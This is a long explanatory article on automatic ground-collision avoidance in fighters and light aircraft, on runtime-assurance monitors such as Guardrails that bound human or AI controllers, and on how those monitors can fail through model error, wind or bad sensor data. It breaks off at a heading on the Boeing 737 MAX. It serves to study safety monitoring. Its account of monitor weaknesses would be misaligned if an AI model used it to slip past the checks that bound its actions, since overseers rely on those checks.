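Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page from the aircraft's manufacturer, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 75% of pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives the same figure for deaths but roughly half for losses, perhaps because it counted different years. By either count, these crashes are unusually deadly. Pilots often have time to eject after an engine failure, but they don't try to eject if they are unconscious or don't realize they are about to hit the ground.

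Fighters already had warning systems, but Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give three reasons why these were not enough: false alarms reduced pilots' trust, an incapacitated pilot could not respond, and even an alert pilot might misunderstand the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011), a paper by engineers on the project, argued that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that also flies the aircraft out of danger.

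In 2016, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness while training in an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes the student's later meeting with the system's test team. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, gives the heights and speeds:

| Event | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor first calls for the student to recover | 12,320 ft | 587 knots |
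| Second call, two seconds later, in a 55-degree dive | 10,800 ft | 613 knots |
| Third call, just under two seconds later; Auto GCAS starts the recovery | 8,760 ft | 652 knots |

The instructor gave three correct warnings in about four seconds, but the unconscious student could not respond. The student regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled harder on the controls. Jackman (2016) reported the event in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* as the system's fourth confirmed save.

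### How the system decides when to act

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors. It relies on the aircraft's navigation equipment and a digital map of ground heights. Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 presentation by NASA's manager for the project, sets out the calculation that the computer performs during flight:

1. The computer simulates a recovery from the aircraft's present position, speed and attitude. The simulated aircraft continues for a short delay, rolls to wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs. The model includes the aircraft's weight, its configuration and the thrust available.
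2. The computer scans the map around the predicted path, using an area shaped like a fan or a circle. It divides this area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which reduces the landscape to a single profile.
3. It allows for errors in the measured position, in the map and in how precisely the autopilot will fly the recovery.
4. It compares the recovery path with the terrain profile. While the recovery would still clear the ground with the required margin, the pilot keeps control. At the last moment when this is true, the computer checks that its data are sound and commands the recovery.

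An airliner's terrain warning projects the present flight path forward and typically sounds 30 seconds before impact. Auto GCAS projects the path of an escape manoeuvre, so it can take control later, when the aircraft is almost at the recovery boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as the backup-manoeuvre method. It is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified system monitors a complex controller, in this case the pilot, and substitutes a safe action when needed.

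The system can wait so long because the F-16 can pull up so hard. For an aircraft that keeps a constant speed v and pulls n times the force of gravity from a dive at angle γ, the height lost before it is level is

height lost = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the student's dive, a 5 g pull would use about 3,800 ft. A 2 g pull would use about 13,400 ft, so it would have had to start before the instructor's first call. Each second of delay at that speed costs a further 900 ft.

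Two arrowheads on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, warn of an activation by moving towards each other and meeting when the system is about to act. The pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery before the system would do so automatically. The autopilot takes control all at once instead of gradually blending its commands with the pilot's, as in some experimental aircraft.

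### Why avoiding nuisance ranks above preventing crashes

The designers followed three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system should manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

It makes sense for Auto GCAS to rank preventing collisions last among its priorities, because pilots can switch it off, and then it prevents nothing. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of ground collisions but activated so often that pilots switched it off for a fifth of their flying. It would prevent about 78% of collisions. A less sensitive version that prevented 90% and always stayed on would save more people. The real difference could be larger, because pilots would be most tempted to switch the system off during low flying, when they need it most.

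A nuisance activation also does more harm than a nuisance alert, because an unnecessary 5 g pull-up ruins an attack run and may send the aircraft towards others in its formation. The first rule similarly guards against bad data. If the computer's position estimate is unreliable, the system does nothing, and the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

The rules came from long experience. According to Skoog, engineers spent 22 years developing the technology on a modified F-16, which made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 pilots. In 1995, the system saved the test aircraft.

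### Using pilots' own pull-ups to set the margin

To avoid interfering, the system must act later than a competent pilot would. To measure how late that is, the designers had test pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. After each run the pilots rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify pull-ups that had come earlier or later than the pilot intended.

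The nuisance budget is the time between the moment a pilot would pull up and the last moment at which the strongest possible recovery would just clear the ground. A recovery that starts within this interval does not feel premature, because the pilot would already have pulled up. Lyons and colleagues report that earlier projects had defined nuisance by height above the ground, but measuring it in time worked better. A single equation could approximate the limit for all aircraft, since the calculated recovery already reflects how well each one can manoeuvre.

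All the system's errors have to fit within the nuisance budget. If the budget were 1.5 seconds, an aircraft in the student's dive would lose 1,350 ft in that time, far more than most map errors. An aircraft descending at 3,000 ft per minute would lose only 75 ft, so a 100 ft allowance for errors would make the system act before the pilot's own limit and cause a nuisance activation. Accurate maps and navigation therefore matter most in shallow, low-level flight.

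The flight tests used the same measure, available reaction time, which is how much longer a pilot could wait before a recovery would fail. Crews aimed an F-16 at a mountain near Edwards Air Force Base in California, starting with at least four seconds. When they recreated particular accidents, they reduced this to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, and stopped earlier if they became uncomfortable. Air Force testers normally class anything under 2.5 seconds as high risk and require a well-proven automatic recovery below 1.5 seconds.

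### Aircraft and pilots saved

Counts of the system's saves differ mainly because they were made at different times. In about 2021, AFRL credited Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, all in F-16s.

These counts come from organisations that developed the system, and counting a save means judging what would have happened without it. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when a distracted pilot might have looked up a second later. Even so, unnecessary recoveries should be rare among the recorded saves, because the nuisance budget delays the system until after the pilot's normal limit.

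AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, which matches a design estimate based on past accidents. The service record is consistent with that figure but too short to confirm it. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 Air Force account in which no equipped aircraft had flown into terrain. If the true success rate were 74%, ten successful saves in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

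Auto GCAS does not protect against other kinds of accident. Mid-air collisions caused about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL, which has developed a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. The combined system was flight-tested successfully in 2017 but still lacked a suitable encrypted data link between aircraft. An automatic pull-up also cannot fix a power failure or damage to the aircraft. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports a crash after a partial loss of power, and *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) describes one that may have followed a bird strike.

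The US Air Force began fitting the system to the F-35 in 2019. By the following summer, 92% of the F-35As in the Air Force and Air National Guard had the software, but there were no recorded saves yet, Asia Times reported. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime.

More air forces are now adopting automatic recovery:

- U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing expansion and upgrades on the F-16.
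- The US Navy is about to begin installation on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.
- Taiwan asked the United States to speed up its programme after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. The two sides have been testing new flight-control software released in July, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).
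- Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s, the Israeli newspaper article Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on 2 December 2026.

### What made test pilots trust it

Lyons and colleagues studied trust in Auto GCAS among 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards. The pilots first completed an online survey about their attitudes and experience. Two to four researchers then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

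The pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and the arrowheads on the display helped them anticipate its actions. The recovery was familiar because they had been trained to fly the same wings-level 5 g pull-up.

The study is better evidence of why these test pilots trusted the system than of how much pilots in general trust it. It was qualitative and had no comparison group. Test pilots know far more about a system's design than most squadron pilots do, and the ones in the study had watched this system work repeatedly. Skoog, who managed the project, co-wrote the study. Fighter Sweep reported that none of the current and former F-16 pilots it interviewed disliked the system, but the sample was informal.

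Too much trust could also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect a rescue every time might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can fly. The nuisance budget assumes that pilots fly as they did before the system. If they began to rely on it for routine pull-ups, even a small failure rate would matter much more.

### Simulated rescues in a light aircraft

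Accidents in general aviation, which consists mostly of small private aircraft, killed 414 people in the United States in 2019. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal general aviation accidents and save about 110 lives a year if every aircraft had it. A committee of RTCA (2020), a US body that writes aviation equipment standards, recommended a more modest tool that would use NASA's technology to improve pilots' awareness of terrain. The FAA has since sponsored tests of automatic recovery using NASA's EVAA software.

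A light aircraft cannot copy the F-16's recovery because certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, but its low speed partly makes up for this. By the same formula as before, a 2 g pull-up at 100 knots from a 20-degree dive uses only about 50 ft. A greater problem is that a small piston engine cannot lift the aircraft over a steep ridge. EVAA therefore simulates three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It takes over only when the last safe escape is about to become unsafe, which gives the pilot more time and reduces nuisance activations.

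Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested the software on a simulated Cessna 172. They generated 64,493 random starting conditions over a 2,500-square-mile region of southern California, half of it flat and half mountainous. Airspeed, bank angle, wind and rate of descent varied. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and a second carried out any recovery that EVAA commanded.

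EVAA activated in 49,804 of the runs. The aircraft avoided the ground in 98.45% of these and crashed in the other 771. Many crashes occurred close to stalling speed or in the mountains, where the aircraft had little ability to climb. Right turns succeeded 98.8% of the time and left turns 96.6%, probably because EVAA predicted the path of a left turn less accurately.

The simulations show that the recovery logic works in a wide range of situations as long as the system stays switched on, but not that it would prevent 98% of real accidents. The researchers chose the starting conditions at random rather than from accident records, and excluded any in which the aircraft needed a recovery from the first moment. Every simulated aircraft also carried the same load, a single pilot and a fixed amount of fuel.

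### Unneeded activations on ordinary flights

The Tulsa team also tested how often EVAA would interfere with pilots. They used position broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021 to reconstruct each flight, then ran the software on it. The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours of flying. EVAA would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour, with at least one activation in 34% of the segments.

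Most activations happened near runways. EVAA suppresses recoveries inside a rectangle around each runway in its database, which reduced the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34% in the March data. But aircraft often triggered the system just before they entered the rectangle.

Touch-and-go landings, in which a pilot lands and immediately takes off again, made the problem worse. Student pilots practise them by circling the same runway, so one badly placed boundary could cause an activation on every circuit. About 4% of the segments had five or more activations. An automatic pull-up could itself be hazardous then, since the aircraft is low and slow and the student is trying to land.

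Some of the activations came from errors in the data. Satellite positions sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when the aircraft was probably on it. In fewer than 1% of cases, the recorded altitude dropped almost to zero for a few seconds. The broadcasts do not include bank angle, so the researchers had to calculate it from changes in position, and they had no wind data. On one flight, the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any recorded runway, and the researchers judged several activations to be justified. The 34% figure therefore somewhat overstates how often the system would interfere unnecessarily.

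Results from a real aircraft were much more favourable. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours, with EVAA connected to a commercially available autopilot and automatic throttle. The aircraft avoided terrain in recreations of past accidents. The paper reports few nuisance activations in cruise, at 500 ft above the ground or around airports, but the tests also exposed critical software deficiencies.

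At the rate in the Tulsa replay, 61 hours of flying would have produced about 120 activations, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two teams used different versions of EVAA. The test aircraft had its own sensors, while the replay relied on reconstructed data. The experienced test crews also probably flew more precisely than the students. Running both versions on the same recorded flights would show how much of the difference came from the software.

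The flight test was also too short to show that nuisance activations are rare enough. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of no more than one per 1,000 hours in cruise above mountains. Even if the test aircraft had flown its 61 hours without one, the test would have ruled out only rates above about one per 20 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the system meets the goal would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation.

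The Tulsa researchers suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of any airstrip. This would probably prevent many unneeded activations, but it would also remove protection where most terrain accidents happen. Airliner terrain warning systems addressed the same problem by gradually narrowing the protected area as the aircraft neared the runway.

### Certifying a device that could cause a crash

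Aviation regulators normally limit how often each kind of failure may occur, with stricter limits for failures that have more serious consequences. This approach assumes the flight was safe before the equipment failed. Auto GCAS acts when a crash is already likely, so a failed rescue usually leaves the people on board no worse off. But the system could activate wrongly and fly a safe aircraft into danger.

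LeClair and colleagues, whose proposals are not FAA policy, want regulators to judge the system mainly by its risk ratio, as they do for TCAS. For Auto GCAS, the calculation is

risk ratio = (crashes outside its design + failed rescues + crashes it causes) / crashes without it

Suppose a fleet would have 100 ground collisions without the system. Twenty are outside its design, for example because it does not operate with the landing gear down. It prevents 78 of the other 80 but causes three new crashes. The fleet then has 25 crashes instead of 100, a risk ratio of 0.25. If the system caused 80 new crashes instead of three, the ratio would be above 1 and the fleet would be safer without it.

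LeClair and colleagues propose a more lenient standard for failed rescues than for crashes the system causes. A rescue system would need to fail less often than an average pilot would from the same position, and they use one failure in 1,000 as an example. The simulated Cessna failed about 15 times in 1,000, though perhaps in harder conditions than they had in mind. For wrong activations that create a risk of collision, they suggest limits of one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours in cruise, borrowed from the FAA's rules for false resolution advisories.

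Such limits would be safe only if pilots stopped nearly all the wrong activations. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. If Auto GCAS could prevent 26% of them, it would avoid about one fatal accident every 400,000 hours. Wrong activations as frequent as the proposed cruise limit allows would cancel that benefit if one in four caused a fatal crash. At the limit for flight near airports, one in 40 would be enough. The comparison is rough because the accident rate averages all phases of flight.

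LeClair and colleagues describe several ways to keep a wrong activation from causing a crash. The collision-avoidance software should be separate from the autopilot, which would limit any command to normal rates of movement. The system should clearly alert the pilot to what the aircraft is doing, and the pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately. In daylight and good visibility, a pilot could probably recognise a mistaken manoeuvre in time. In cloud, the pilot would first have to compare several instruments, and might disconnect a correct recovery.

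They also want manufacturers to run many simulations to look for rare, harmful activations, since flight tests alone would miss most of them. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as evidence that regulators must count the crashes a safety system might cause as well as those it prevents.

### Why airliners do not have it

Airliners still only warn their crews about terrain. One obstacle is that aviation rules restrict the use of autopilots close to the ground. After take-off, for example, US airline crews generally may not engage the autopilot below 500 ft unless the aircraft's approved manual allows it. LeClair and colleagues say that these restrictions do not prevent certification of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system but could limit its usefulness, and they propose an exception for emergency recoveries.

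The potential benefit is also much smaller than on fighters. An airliner has two pilots, who rarely lose consciousness, and it seldom flies low except near an airport. Automatic recovery could still have helped in some of the 24 events in which IATA found that crews responded inadequately to a terrain warning. But by 2017, commercial aircraft had only 0.02 terrain accidents per million flights. Even a system that prevented all of these would improve safety only if it caused fewer than one crash per 50 million flights.

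Interference with satellite navigation makes that standard harder to meet. It already causes false "Pull up" warnings in airliners, and Auto GCAS also relies on satellite positions and a terrain map. An airliner version would have to detect a false position before acting on it, because the crew might have only a few seconds to recognise the mistake and override the climb.

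## Limiting a pilot or an AI controller in flight: the X-62A tests

In September 2024, a pilot at Edwards tested a system called Guardrails in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software, including AI pilots, can also fly. Guardrails takes control gradually as the aircraft nears a limit, whereas Auto GCAS takes control all at once. Both systems use runtime assurance, an approach that engineers hope will let aircraft use AI controllers that nobody can fully verify.

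### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Runtime assurance grew out of a design called the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues about upgrading control software safely while it runs. Sha, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008).

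Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but block it from adding, changing or deleting items. A simple checker then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct regardless of how the fast program works.

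Controlling an aircraft is harder, because often no simple check can show that a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only where the command leads. If the aircraft might end up in a state that a simpler controller could not stabilise, the system rejects the command. Otherwise it gives the command the benefit of the doubt. The design has four parts:

- The complex controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. It may be a person, a neural network or any other software.
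- The backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it.
- The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft.
- The switch passes on the commands of one controller or the other.

Sha gives an example from an aircraft in service, the Boeing 777. Its main flight-control software is complex and works efficiently in a wide range of conditions. Its second controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main software should keep the aircraft within the states that this older design can handle.

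The designer must also decide when the switch should return control. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Another design might return control as soon as the aircraft is back inside its limits, but a pilot who kept pushing toward the limit would then trigger the backup again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such rapid switching can wear out actuators and feel abrupt to passengers. One remedy is to mix the two controllers' commands near the limit, as Guardrails does.

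### Why the design suits learned controllers

Hobbs and colleagues put the strictest standard in commercial aviation at one failure per billion flight hours. Engineers relying on test flights alone would need about three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a neural network meets this standard. That would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years, and engineers would have to start the test again whenever they retrained the network.

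Mathematical proof is an alternative for small networks, such as those Katz and colleagues checked for ACAS Xu. But *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states that such methods do not scale to the large networks in modern self-driving software.

Runtime assurance avoids the problem because the safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works. A larger network does not make the monitor and backup harder to verify, and engineers need not verify them again after retraining the network. The backup can itself be a neural network, provided the monitor checks each path the backup proposes and the aircraft can always follow the last path that passed.

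Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the complex controller. If it constantly ran into its limits, the backup would fly most of the time and the aircraft would get little done.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International first published F3269, its standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which developers show before flight that a component is reliable enough. Nagarajan and colleagues helped write this edition and described its requirements while the committee was still voting on the draft.

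The monitor, switch and backup must all meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For example, if a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, these three parts must meet the highest level, but the autopilot need not.

The manufacturer must also show that, at every point where the complex function operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer must develop it or forbid operation there. For example, if the backup worked only above 150 knots, the AI controller would have to stay above that speed, even if it could fly well at 120.

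The safety parts also must not rely directly on data from unverified sources, so an "input manager" has to check it first. When several monitors indicate different recoveries, the switch must still receive one unambiguous choice.

One example in the draft, from an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a verified recovery function takes over, and the human pilot can disconnect the autopilot as a second safeguard. In another example, from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone that leaves its permitted area ends its flight before reaching a populated one. This backup is acceptable only because the drone flies over empty land.

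### How Guardrails divides control

F3269 leaves it to manufacturers to work out when the backup should take over. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one method, which has four steps:

1. Engineers write each limit as a function h that is zero at the limit and positive inside it. For a minimum altitude of 18,700 ft, h is the aircraft's altitude minus 18,700 ft. If there are several limits, h is the smallest of their values.
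2. They choose a backup manoeuvre. On the X-62A this was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without sending it through the floor or ceiling.
3. In flight, the computer simulates the backup, as Auto GCAS does, and finds the smallest value of h along the way. The safe set contains the states from which h never falls below zero and the manoeuvre ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely.
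4. The computer mixes the pilot's command with the backup's according to this predicted margin.

The mixing rule is

u = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup's command), with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

where h is now the smallest margin predicted along the backup manoeuvre, and β sets how close to the limit the backup takes effect. Suppose a jet is descending 900 ft above its floor and the simulated recovery would lose 400 ft. The predicted margin is then 500 ft. The table uses β = 0.01 per foot, and its last column assumes that the pilot is pushing the nose down for 0 g while the backup commands a 3 g pull-up:

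| Predicted margin | Pilot's share of the command | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 99.3% | 0.02 g |
| 300 ft | 95% | 0.15 g |
| 200 ft | 86% | 0.4 g |
| 100 ft | 63% | 1.1 g |
| 50 ft | 39% | 1.8 g |
| 0 ft | 0% | 3 g |

The mixture reaches the 1 g needed for level flight at a margin of about 110 ft, so a pilot who kept pushing would end up flying roughly level 110 ft above the floor. Pushing harder, for −1 g, would bring the aircraft down to about 70 ft. Doubling β would halve both distances, but control would then pass to the backup in half the height.

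When the predicted margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup alone controls the aircraft. The computer has already established that the backup's path stays inside the limits, so the aircraft does too. This proof of safety holds whatever the pilot commands and whether or not the pilot is human.

Guardrails belongs to a family of methods that use control barrier functions. These let the margin h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

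rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with the margin. If α(h) is h divided by 10 seconds, an aircraft 1,000 ft above its floor may descend at 100 ft per second, but at 100 ft it may descend at only 10 ft per second. It never quite reaches the floor.

Most barrier methods search for the permitted command closest to the pilot's. This interferes less than a fixed mixing rule but needs more computing power. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, calculate that a search using a simulated backup manoeuvre requires 72 equations at every update for an aircraft model with eight variables. The mixing rule requires only the eight equations that describe the backup manoeuvre.

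### The flights of September 2024

The X-62A flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The research team, which published the results in March 2026, worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School and had the pilot deliberately try to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured g briefly exceeded them |
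| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Climbed at the ceiling, then dived at the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild up-and-down oscillation |
| A geofence, the edge of a forbidden area | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross |
| Geofence, floor and g limits together | Attacked them repeatedly, once for 10 minutes | The aircraft stayed above the floor and inside the fence, with small g overshoots |

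The amount of control left to the pilot varied. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some influence. In the geofence test, λ was close to 1 throughout the 25-second attack. The pilot regained control quickly when turning away from a limit. In one combined test, the pilot approached the floor while pulling up hard, and Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped the command at 4 g.

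Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured g violated its limits by fractions of a g, far less than the pilot had asked for. Guardrails enforced the g limits by capping the command. In its model, the aircraft's g moves smoothly towards the commanded value and never passes it, but the real aircraft overshot. Setting the cap slightly inside the true limit would probably fix this, but would reduce manoeuvrability a little.

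The tests show that the method works on a full-sized jet against a determined opponent, but they don't show how often it would fail. If every test point had a 19% chance of failure, all 14 would still succeed about one time in twenty. The team also chose the test conditions, and the floor was high enough that crossing it would not have hurt anyone. Singletary runs a company that sells safety software of this kind.

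A human flew every test, although the X-62A can carry an AI pilot. An AI might change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick. The proof covers such rapid commands for the modelled aircraft, but they could expose differences between the model and the real aircraft that slower commands would not. Tests with an AI controller would need to include rapid commands as well as ordinary flying.

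### The guarantee depends on the model

The model behind the proof treats the aircraft as a point mass that always travels in the direction its nose points. It leaves out wind and has no equation for changes in speed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly during some of the tests. The computer checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so in principle the path could cross a limit between two checks.

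Singletary and colleagues argue that a simple model can still give useful assurances about a complex machine, and cite earlier successes with drones and walking robots. In their own preliminary tests, a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h stopped before a geofence. But they do not calculate how far the X-62A could stray outside its limits when the model is wrong.

Wind can carry an aircraft across a boundary that the model predicts it will not cross. In the simulations by van Wijk and colleagues, an aircraft flies at 200 m/s and its backup is a turn at up to 45 degrees of bank, which gives a radius of about 4.1 km at the full angle. If the aircraft were heading straight at a geofence and started the turn at the last moment the model allows, in still air it would just touch the fence after 32 seconds. A steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it about 660 m across. The computer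 would detect the drift, but the backup would already have full control and could not turn more tightly without a steeper bank.

The simplest protection is a robust margin, like the allowances for sensor error in the braking example. The designer would treat the fence as 660 m closer than it is. Since the wind could blow from any direction, all sides would need the same margin. In a square airspace 20 km across, that would remove 13% of the area, even on calm days.

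Reachability analysis can recover some of this space by calculating every state the aircraft could reach, given bounds on the wind and other errors. The monitor checks a widening tube of possible paths instead of one predicted path. An aircraft that has to turn only 30 degrees to fly parallel to the fence spends less time drifting, so a margin of about 230 m would be enough.

Calculating the tube exactly takes a lot of computation. Dividing each of the model's eight variables into 50 values, for example, makes 39 trillion combinations. Engineers therefore use approximations, but safe ones make the tube larger than it needs to be, which loses some of the space gained. The tube also protects only against errors within the assumed bounds, so a 30 m/s wind could still carry the aircraft across the fence.

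Probabilistic bounds allow more room to fly by accepting a small chance of crossing the fence. Suppose the wind towards the fence follows a bell curve from day to day, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 m/s. A margin of 540 m would then be enough for 95% of turns, 770 m for 99% and 1,040 m for 99.9%. The designer can choose the risk openly, but the percentages are accurate only if the assumed distribution is, and engineers have the least data on the rare strong winds that matter most. Measuring the wind in flight, in line with Ruchkin and colleagues' proposal to monitor assumptions continuously, would allow a smaller margin on calm days.

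### Fighting over the controls

The mixing rule caused the oscillation in the altitude test. As the pilot pushed towards the floor, the backup gained control and raised the aircraft. As the margin grew, the pilot regained control and pushed down again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. The system also began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which reduced the airspace the pilot could use.

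Van Wijk and colleagues, who include two of the Guardrails researchers, propose calculating λ instead of reading it from a fixed curve. Their controller gives the backup the smallest share that satisfies the barrier condition at every point along the predicted path. Suppose the pilot's command would shrink the margin 20 ft per second too fast, and handing full control to the backup would improve that rate by 80 ft per second. The backup then needs a share of 20/80, or 25%.

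In simulation, an aircraft under the fixed mixing rule rolled back and forth while flying along a geofence, while the new controller held it steady. The method requires 24 equations per update instead of 72. It still gives the backup the same share of every control, so a pilot who needs help only with the turn also loses some control over the pull-up. The researchers have not reported a flight test.

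### When the monitor cannot see the danger

A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still fail if its information is wrong, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX. The altitude and position limits on the X-62A needed only the aircraft's own navigation data. A self-driving car also has to detect obstacles, usually with a neural network, and a monitor that relied on the same network would miss whatever the network missed.

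Bansal and colleagues give the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses laser measurements and simple geometry. Engineers can prove that it detects any object at least k·x + b tall at distance x, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee also limits the car's speed. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, the detector would be guaranteed to detect a 1 m object within 40 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay could then travel at up to about 73 km/h. To guarantee stopping for a 0.5 m object, it would have to stay below about 42 km/h.

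The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator by making the neural network miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and stopped in all ten with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the monitor still stopped the car because it could not tell the lanes apart. As a result, the car finished only one route in ten.

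Bansal and colleagues reduced these unnecessary stops by letting the monitor use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The car then finished seven in ten routes, still without a collision. In a separate simulation, the monitor reported the missed obstacle to the planning software instead of braking at once, and the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs.

They prove that using lane data preserves the original guarantee as long as lane detection works. They defend this assumption by comparing it to the assumption that the brakes work, since a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. But if the network misses an obstacle and also places the lane wrongly, the monitor may ignore a danger it would otherwise have braked for. If both detectors fail and each fault has a 50% chance of passing from one part of the system to the next, the system's chance of failing is 75% with no monitor,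 50% with the original monitor and 62.5% with the one that uses lane data.

Such double failures may also be more common than the argument implies, because glare or fog could affect both detectors, which use the same cameras. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Safe commands that ruin the mission

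A vehicle can obey every safety limit and still fail at its job. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car a route with required checkpoints, restricted areas and a limited fuel budget. They then introduced faults that made its planner skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel, and ran each type of monitor 108 times:

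| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Checks the mission's present state | 41% | 44% |
| Predicts both driving safety and the mission | 59% | 73% |

The Simplex monitor checked only for dangers such as collisions, so it detected no mission faults. Checking the mission's present state did not help either, because the alert often came too late to save the mission. As with terrain warnings, the monitor had to predict the future state.

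This result depends partly on what engineers count as safety. A restricted area is much like the geofence on the X-62A, and Guardrails would have treated it as a limit from the start. Checkpoints and fuel are harder to include because the monitor would need a model of the whole journey. Under F3269, those extra rules would have to meet the same assurance level as the rest of the monitor, and they become harder to verify as the monitor grows.

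## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic protection acting on a false reading

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months after software repeatedly lowered the nose in response to a false sensor reading. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Boeing had designed the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to lower the nose when it is dangerously high, and MCAS worked as designed, but the nose was not high on either flight.

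### What MCAS was for

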